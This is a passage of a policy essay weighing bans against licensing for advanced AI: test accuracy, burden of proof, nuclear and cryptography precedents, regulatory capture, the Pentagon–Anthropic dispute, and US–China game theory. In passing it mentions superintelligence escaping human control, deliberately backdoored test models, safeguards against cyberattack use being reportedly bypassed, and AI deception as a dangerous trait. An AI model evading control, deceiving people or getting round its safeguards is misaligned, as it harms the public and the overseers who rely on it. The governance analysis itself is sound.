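A second test would help if it had different weaknesses. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and the regulator blocks any project that fails either test. Together the tests catch 99% of dangerous projects, and the chance of missing at least one falls from 65% to about 10%. The number of harmless projects blocked nearly doubles, to 97. But if a model can recognise both tests and behave well in both, the second adds cost and catches few dangerous projects that the first missed.

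Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage a missed project can do. Let L be the loss if one dangerous project goes ahead, and B the benefit of one harmless project. A government could let every project go ahead, use the single test, or ban them all:

| Policy | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Harmless projects stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10 | 0 | 10L |
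| Use the test | 1 | 49.5 | L + 49.5B |
| Ban everything | 0 | 990 | 990B |

The test is better than allowing everything if L, the damage a dangerous project would do, is more than 5.5 times B, the average value of a harmless project. The ban is better than the test if L is more than 940.5 times B. If B is $100 million, the government should use the test when L is between $550 million and $94 billion, and ban everything when L is higher.

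An AI that helped criminals steal $1 billion would fall within the range where testing is best. If the test missed it, the government could compensate the victims, make the developer withdraw the model and improve the test. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have learned a great deal from such failures. Human extinction is far above that range, and nobody could learn from a miss that caused it. A person who thinks a single system could kill everyone therefore has good reason to reject a test that catches 90%, or even 99%, of dangerous systems.

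The table overstates the ban's benefits, however, because it counts all ten dangerous projects as stopped. If one continued in secret, the ban would miss as many dangerous projects as the test and would stop about 940 more harmless ones. Licences have the same weakness, since a developer who fails the test might also continue in secret. The choice between testing and banning therefore depends partly on which policy people are more likely to evade.

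A real regulator would know much less than this imaginary one. Nobody knows what share of AI projects is dangerous, and nobody can measure how many catastrophic systems a test catches, because there have been none to try it on. Researchers can roughly estimate a test's accuracy by deliberately building models with hidden faults and checking whether the test finds them, but an accidental fault in a more capable model may be harder to find.

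### Who has to prove what

No test will settle every case, so the law also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Suppose developers can prove 600 of 1,000 projects safe, officials can prove 5 dangerous, and nobody can settle the other 395. Those 395 go ahead if the government has to prove danger, but stop if developers have to prove safety. In this example, the burden of proof affects far more projects than a better test would.

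An analysis by the California Assembly quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. A report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma" (Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*). The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a partial answer because the law makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Until legislators act, though, projects whose danger is uncertain can go ahead.

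Governments can find it very hard to prove danger. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, which was already known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. An AI regulator would have to make its case about a newer technology, often with evidence that the developer controls.

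That is one reason to put the burden of proof on developers. They understand their systems best, they can pay for tests, and they will earn the profits if all goes well, while much of the harm would fall on other people. American drug companies already bear this burden, but they test for a limited set of effects in a known species. An AI developer would have to show that a general-purpose system lacks dangerous abilities, and no test can prove that. A developer may do better to show that the system could not do much harm in a particular setting, for example because it has no internet access and can only answer questions about tax.

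A government can also vary the burden with the stakes. A leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That would spare most projects. But a regulator also needs to consider how likely the harm is. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, it will probably kill nobody, yet the expected number of deaths is 1,000. If the regulator had to show that a model would probably cause a disaster before blocking it, it would have to approve this one.

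Scher and colleagues put the burden of proof entirely on those who want to continue the research, because the treaty they propose would stay in force until experts agree that superintelligence can be made safe. A licensing authority could demand the same evidence from each applicant. If no applicant could provide it, licensing would stop the same work as a ban.

### The comparison with nuclear reactors

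People often cite American nuclear power as a case of strict licensing becoming a ban. From 1954 to 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete. Only two reactors authorised since then, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had entered commercial operation by 2025. The owners applied for a licence in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and started selling electricity from the first new reactor in 2023. The project cost more than twice the original estimate.

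Some supporters of a long pause in AI find the history of nuclear power encouraging. Ordinary regulation seems to have held back a powerful industry for decades, without a world government or air strikes. Opponents of strict licensing see the same history as a warning, because having fewer reactors meant burning more coal and gas.

Regulation was one cause of the halt in reactor building, but the history is less clear than either side suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, rarely refused an application outright. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. New safety rules then added to the cost by causing delays and redesigns. Nobody can tell from these figures how many reactors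 companies would have built under lighter rules.

The halt was also incomplete. Companies finished dozens of reactors that already had permission, and American output of nuclear electricity more than doubled during the 1980s. France built most of its reactors in the years when American orders stopped, and China has built dozens since. Strict licensing in one country did little to stop other countries that wanted the technology.

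AI companies would have even more reason to resist or leave. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn gas instead and sell the same electricity, but a company that wants to build AGI has no comparable substitute. An AI company can also serve its model from another continent, whereas a reactor has to be fairly near its customers.

Nuclear power and AI differ most in what a regulator can measure. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The Commission aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage, which across about 94 reactors means at most about one such accident a century. An applicant can use these methods to argue that a design meets the target, and reviewers can check the calculation. AI developers have no accepted method for calculating the chance that a superintelligence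 escapes human control. If a law set them the same target, they couldn't show that they met it, even if their system was safe.

Delay alone could also turn an AI licensing requirement into a ban. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant could wait almost four years for a licence because a reactor runs for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-year review would outlast many generations of models, and few companies would bother to apply. The leading companies could tolerate a review of a few weeks.

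The same licensing law could therefore allow most AI development and prohibit superintelligence. Developers of weaker models could show that their systems lack the abilities needed for a catastrophe, as long as tests can still detect those abilities. A superintelligence would have those abilities, so its developers would have to show that they could control it, and at present nobody knows how. Unlike a ban, a strict licence would let a developer who found a convincing method of control apply for permission without waiting for a legislature or a group of governments to change the law.

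## How criteria and enforcement powers can be abused

A government that can stop a dangerous AI project can also stop a harmless one that it dislikes or that an established company wants blocked. This can happen without corruption, because regulators depend on the industry for much of what they know and officials often pursue several aims at once.

### Rules that protect established firms

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are skewed to serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the idea, argues that an industry usually seeks out its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors, and 100 million customers each pay an extra $1 a year as a result. If five firms share the gain equally, each gets $20 million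 a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer has little reason to fight the rule. Stigler listed control over who may enter the market among the main favours an industry seeks from the state.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, decided which companies could fly between American states. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its control, and in the mid-1970s they charged about half as much as the regulated airlines for trips of similar length.

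Licences for individual workers have a similar record. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality or safety in only 2 of 12. However, research on American midwives found that licensing laws of the early twentieth century cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. The evidence against licensing is therefore much stronger for low-risk work, such as floristry, than for work that can kill people.

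AI companies have lobbied for both stricter and looser rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. A month later *Time* published documents in which OpenAI had urged the European Union not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Someone could honestly hold both views, but both also suited OpenAI. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it proposes, which counts somewhat against the accusation, but a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one. For example, a hypothetical $2 million licence application would add 29% to the cost of a $7 million training run and 0.2% to that of a $1 billion run.

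Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. For AI, this may be the more dangerous kind of capture, because the leading companies are the most likely to build a system that nobody can control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials may also use their powers to punish a company. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could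 do for surveillance.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

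Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Two days later, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract.

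A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. They took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down during a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, the same two judges had doubted whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

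On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

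In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the government by arguing that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Lin blocked the part of Hegseth's order that would have required this.

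The administration did all this without a licensing law. Under such a law, an official who wanted to punish a developer could simply fail its model on a safety test. Even a test applied in good faith may block many harmless projects, so outsiders would have trouble telling a biased refusal from a mistake.

### Terms that widen

The dispute also shows that a legal term can be applied well beyond its original purpose. Congress created the power to exclude a "supply chain risk" in 2010, when it feared attacks on military computer systems. It defined the term as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. In 2026 Hegseth applied the term to an American company that had objected to a contract.

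The appeals court ruled on a similar term in a 2018 law. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors unsure where they stand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, although Congress's wording pointed to different threats.

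In 2026 the Commerce Department stretched the meaning of "export". On 12 June it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

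The government had a serious concern, because researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards against using the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. According to Mayer Brown, the order reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Such warnings can be valuable, but a licensing authority would get many from competitors, who have no reason to report the same faults in their own models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and that nobody outside could tell why it had singled out Anthropic. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos after two weeks and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

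Laws on advanced AI would contain terms at least as open to broad interpretation. Sanders and Casar's bill reportedly covers systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive people. An unfriendly official could find that ability in almost any chatbot. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that makes training more efficient, which could include work on better compilers, faster memory and some pure mathematics.

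### Governments that exempt their own projects

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states wanted to keep control of those matters, and other countries would probably insist on a similar exemption. But military projects are secret, well funded and under pressure to beat a rival, so they may be among the most dangerous.

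A government can regulate others strictly while largely exempting its own projects. The United States required licences and outside inspections for civilian nuclear reactors, but its own weapons plants largely regulated themselves. The strict civilian rules therefore did not protect people living near Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. The FBI raided the plant in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it for the Department of Energy pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

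Advocates of a ban say they want no such exemption. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* stresses that the treaties they favour would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. This is an advantage over laws that cover only companies, but it depends on effective inspections, and the draft treaty would let the United States and China each veto inspections of its own sites.

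### Secret knowledge

Advocates of controls on AI research cite the secrecy rule in the American Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The rule is known as "born secret" because it covers an idea for a nuclear weapon from the moment somebody has it. The government has asked a court to enforce it against the press only once.

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and described it in an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren disliked censorship, but he issued an injunction in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press. During the case, a researcher found reports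 with similar information on the open shelves of a government library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur that explained much the same design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

Warren's reasoning closely resembles the argument for banning AI research. If one possible outcome is the end of the world, almost any restriction seems minor by comparison, even if it has only a small chance of preventing the disaster. Warren had to judge that chance from the statements of government experts, and he could not know that other people were about to publish. A judge in an AI case would have the same difficulty, because several teams often find the same improvement independently.

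Secrecy laws can also protect officials from embarrassment. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission told its staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". An AI authority that could classify research could classify a report about an accident in a government laboratory for the same reason.

Cryptography is a closer comparison with AI because it consists of mathematics and software. Until 1996 the United States regulated strong encryption programs as weapons. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that his encryption program was a munition and he needed an export licence to publish it. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government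 relaxed its rules first, so the constitutional question remained unresolved.

The old rules also did lasting technical damage. American companies built deliberately weak encryption into their products so they could sell them abroad. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers into using this weak encryption, and that about a third of websites with trusted certificates would accept it.

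A similar conflict arose in December 2026. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress, and intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. It was unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

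Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

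The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts delays in publishing a discovery that could endanger systems already in use. She opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and because no country or handful of laboratories can keep mathematics to itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells cryptographic products, so she has a commercial interest, but her distinction is sound. Delaying publication gives banks and hospitals time to replace a weak code, while halting research leaves them with a weakness that defenders haven't found yet.

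Her argument applies less well to research on more capable AI. When a cryptographer finds a weakness, everyone can switch to a better code, but there may be no equivalent fix if a laboratory discovers how to train a superintelligence cheaply. Restricting the research behind such a discovery would at least address the right danger, though Morland's case suggests that the restriction might not hold for long.

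The NSA also has mixed motives, since it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In 2006 the American standards agency approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that it could contain a back door, and the standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. An agency with that history may have good reasons to control research into weak codes, but also a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. VandeHei considers the government's handling of the recent discoveries sensible, but reports that the NSA examines and occasionally slows unreleased models more than the public knew. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

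### Monitoring that spreads to citizens

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used a phone app that showed a green code to healthy people and a red code to those who might be infected. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to the provincial capital to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. Officials turned 1,317 of these customers' codes red to stop them from moving around freely, which the system made easy. The authorities later punished five officials, suggesting that the government was unwilling to defend this misuse.

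Democracies have also extended surveillance beyond its stated purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted the government's view that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked the order in 2013. An official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

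Inspectors can measure a data centre's power use, or check that its cables are too slow for training, without learning anything about its customers. The risk to privacy grows when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them ask it about their health, marriages or politics. Inspectors who could read what a model is working on to catch forbidden research could also read those conversations.

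Controls on research would affect fewer people but intrude more on each of them. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists and track where they work. China's government could use the resulting records to watch scientists who criticise it, and the United States could use them to decide which foreign researchers get visas.

### Which approach leaves more room for abuse

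A ban seems to leave less room for favouritism, at least over the work it forbids, because officials must refuse everyone. If nobody may train a superintelligence, no company gains by befriending the regulator, and Hegseth could not have threatened one developer with a rule that already bound all of them.

But the proposed bans have many exceptions, and under the draft treaty officials would grant special permissions and approve training methods. Companies that had trained a leading model before the treaty took effect could keep selling it, while a newcomer could never train one as large. That would shelter them from new competitors, possibly for decades, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board sheltered the airlines. Publicly available models would limit what they could charge. Still, a company with a strong model might start to support a ban at about the time a ban began to benefit its owners.

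Selective curbing gives officials more decisions to make, and each is a chance to help a friend or hurt an enemy. The opposite claim, that it needs less monitoring, holds only for a while. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s gives inspectors two years to find a secret training run. With the same margin, the higher thresholds in other laws and bills give these figures:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Largest cluster that inspectors could ignore | Approximate cost of the chips |
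|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | 16 H100s | $500,000 |
| 10²⁵ (Sanders and Casar) | 160 H100s | $5 million |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 1,600 H100s | $50 million |

A licensing authority with a threshold of 10²⁵ could therefore leave many more universities and small companies alone. But as training becomes more efficient, it would have to monitor clusters of 16 chips within about two years to catch equally capable systems. A ban that also stopped research might avoid this expansion, but it would require monitoring researchers from the start. Without either kind of monitoring, an authority would have to accept that some dangerous systems will appear and rely on better defences against them.

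*If Anyone Builds It* replies that critics exaggerate the power a ban would create, since governments already regulate many things and have banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It argues that because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, a ban could be no more intrusive for ordinary people than nuclear controls are. The comparison is fair for data centres but less reassuring for research, for two reasons. Nuclear controls included the born-secret rule, and *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a consumer laptop may be enough for advanced AI in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

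Advocates of suppression can add that a race to build AGI would concentrate power far more than any ban. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. A government or company that had a superintelligence and could keep it under control might need none of them. Under a ban, people could still use elections, courts or protest to correct an inspectorate that abused its powers.

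Critics answer that the abuses of enforcement are familiar and would begin at once, while a superintelligence obedient enough to serve a dictator may never exist. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that efforts to restrict AI to a few actors themselves concentrate power. It would be worse still if the people enforcing a ban secretly broke it, because they alone would have a superintelligence and they would also control the inspectors.

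Both sides are probably partly right. The advocates have a convincing case against an unrestrained race, but strict licences could also stop one developer from gaining total dominance, so their argument doesn't by itself favour a ban over licensing. The critics' worry about abuse is strongest where one government enforces the rules alone and keeps its own projects secret, and weaker where rival governments inspect each other, since each would have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating.

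### Safeguards

Published criteria make favouritism easier to prove. If ten developers fail the same test and the government stops only the one that criticised it, a journalist or a court can see the pattern. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on them that applies to every developer. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for something similar during the June dispute. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Regulators would still have to keep some test questions secret, or developers would train their models to answer them.

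The narrow 2010 law helped Anthropic in one court. It requires the defense secretary to consult other officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and inform Congress. The government admitted that it had made procedural errors, which gave Lin a ground for her ruling that did not depend on anyone's motives. But Hegseth had also used the 2018 law, and that designation survived. A careful AI law would therefore have to be the only law officials can use to stop a model on safety grounds. Otherwise, they could choose whichever law has the fewest conditions.

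Courts are slow for this industry. Lin gave her final judgment six months after the events, while OpenAI replaced its best model in about two months. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A customer sued over the June export order, but the order lasted only 18 days. Short legal deadlines would help, as would judges with security clearance and their own technical advisers. Even then, judges tend to defer when the government says national security is at stake, and human extinction is the largest such threat it could claim. Judicial review may therefore be weakest in the cases that matter most to supporters of a ban.

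Shared control makes it harder for a regulator to favour its own interests. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two tasks in 1974. A government could likewise withhold the power to grant AI licences from the Pentagon and the NSA, which want to use the models themselves. Between countries, requiring American and Chinese inspectors to agree would make it hard for either country to favour its own companies. This would not protect other countries if the two agreed to divide the exceptions between themselves, so other governments would need votes, or at least access to the evidence.

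An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power. The power behind the collection of phone records lapsed in June 2015, and Congress restored it only after forbidding bulk collection. Putting an expiry date on a ban's training limits would be risky, because developers could stockpile chips and ideas until the limits ended. It makes more sense to put one on the most intrusive powers, such as those to track scientists or inspect what a model is computing. However, Congress had renewed the phone-records power several times before Snowden's leak, when most of the public did not know how the government was using it. Expiry dates are of little use unless inspectors also have to report publicly whom they have watched and what they found.

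## What states could do: restrain, fund, build together or compete

Only governments can lawfully seize a company's chips, jail its managers or impose sanctions on another country, so both a ban and a licensing system depend on them. But governments also want what powerful AI might give them, such as better weapons and faster economic growth. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

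A worldwide ban would need the United States and China to lead it, and they are the two countries with the best chance of winning the race. Nobody else is strong enough to force them to stop, so they would have to choose restraint themselves. Coercion could only help with everyone else.

One country can begin licensing on its own, but licensing for the most advanced projects comes under the same pressure. Suppose a new model fails an American regulator's safety tests while intelligence services report that a Chinese company is three months behind. Refusing the licence might give up the American lead, so the government would have a strong reason to relax the tests. A Chinese regulator would face the same temptation. Each country would then tend to lower its standard for its most advanced projects towards its rival's, though both could still be strict about projects that don't affect the race.

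### When two rivals can stop

A simple game shows when restraint is possible. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI projects or race. The scores are invented and run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for winning the race. If both states restrain their projects, the balance of power stays the same and each scores 60. If only one races and avoids a catastrophe, it scores 100 and the other scores 20. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so each scores 60 on average.

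Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do. Multiplying the scores by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives these results, with state A's score first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever State B does, State A does better by racing. It scores 90 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 48 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and score 48, although both would have scored 60 if they had held back.

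Now suppose both governments put the risk at 50% when one state races and 60% when both do:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

If its rival is restrained, a state no longer gains by racing, which scores 50 against 60 for restraint. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, which scores 24 against 10 for restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and a race are each stable once both sides expect them. With these scores, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk from a single racer rises above 40%.

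In the assurance game, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do the same. If the risks were 70% and 80%, a 17% chance would be enough. Greater fear therefore lets states cooperate with less trust, but only if both governments share it. If A believes the risks are 10% and 20%, it will race whatever B does. B will then race too, even if it believes the higher figures. Scientific evidence that both governments accept could therefore do more for an agreement than a warning that convinces only one of them.

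In the assurance game, inspections reassure each government that the other has stopped, while in the prisoner's dilemma they have to make cheating a worse choice than restraint. Suppose a government scores 60 if both sides hold back, 90 if it cheats and its rival notices too late, and 48 if it cheats and the rival notices early enough to join the race. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of early detection is above 71%. Sanctions could also change the game if they lowered a cheat's score by more than the 30 points it would gain by racing alone.

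The game leaves out disagreements within governments, the fact that governments choose repeatedly, and the possibility that companies will race without their permission. It also treats restraint as a single option, though a government could slow development without stopping it. Still, it shows how both sides in the debate can be right about different situations. Those who think states will never stop usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think a treaty is realistic expect fear to turn it into an assurance game.

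### Four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each on four risks: people losing control of AI, malicious people misusing it, great powers going to war, and the world getting stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

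| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In "Off Switch and Halt", governments build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and decide later whether to use them. A government that isn't convinced a halt is necessary could still support this preparation. In "Light-Touch", companies keep developing AI with little government interference. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. "Threat of Sabotage" is the deterrence that Hendrycks and his colleagues call MAIM.

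The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. In rating its risk of war as low, they seem to assume that the great powers agree to the halt. If one power refused and the others tried to stop it by force, the risk would be closer to that of "Threat of Sabotage". They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits, and isn't a complete strategy.

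The four scenarios leave out public funding for safer projects and a single project shared by many countries. The main options differ in how many developers they leave in the race and in what they demand of other countries:

| Option | Developers left at the frontier | Demand on states outside the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One country pauses | Those in other countries | None |
| The United States and China agree to stop, then extend the deal | None, if everyone complies | Join and admit inspectors, or lose access to AI chips |
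| Governments fund projects that meet safety criteria | As many as before, or more | None |
| Many countries build one joint project | One | Give up large training runs of their own |
| One country builds a national project | One in that country, plus its foreign rivals | Accept its dominance or compete |

### Pausing alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. Six months may be too short to make advanced AI much safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If both estimates are right, the United States would lose its lead if it paused for that long without China.

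A shorter pause could still be useful as an offer. In the assurance game, a state that visibly stops gives its rival a reason to stop too, and the American lead limits how much the United States would lose if the attempt failed. If China hadn't responded after three months, the United States could resume with about half its lead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offer would fail, because China would gain most by racing while the United States paused.

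Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of advanced AI from them. He thinks current models are far more informative, which is a reason to slow down at the present level of ability and keep studying existing models. Under the draft treaty, though, researchers could not train comparable models to test their ideas.

### A deal between the United States and China

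An agreement between the United States and China would be easier to negotiate than one among 190 countries, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But under the draft treaty, other countries would have little say in the rules they were pressed to accept, which would give them a reason to resist even if they fear AI.

Smaller countries also have some power, because AI companies want their customers. At a UN summit in Barbados, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed requiring companies to accept common safety principles before they get access to markets. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted a condition of sale that would let governments cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, allAfrica reports.

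In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls on every country to require licences before both development and release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also wants to halt work on the most dangerous abilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His proposal would therefore ban some work and selectively curb the rest.

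Restricting market access could influence a company that depends on worldwide sales, but it would do much less to stop a military project or a company that uses its best model only to build the next one.

### Paying for safer projects

McGinnis, and later Kaushal and Nolan, proposed public funding for safer projects. Such funding needs no treaty and no inspectors abroad. Unlike a ban, which only threatens punishment, it also rewards developers for accepting safety conditions.

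The effect of public funding on the race depends on who gets the money. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity between teams is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If public money raised that lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. If the money instead went to the second team and cut the lead to 0.05, the risk would rise to 95%. A government that spreads grants among several promising companies may therefore make the race closer and more dangerous, even if each company is sincere about safety.

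The model assumes the teams always cut precautions when a rival gets close. A government could prevent this by making the precautions a condition of the grant, but only while the company values the grant more than winning. McGinnis's modest budget would probably not be enough to influence companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing. It would achieve more if it paid for safety research that every developer can use.

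Kaushal and Nolan suggested funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Other governments might see such funding as a bid for military dominance, whatever its safety criteria, and start projects of their own.
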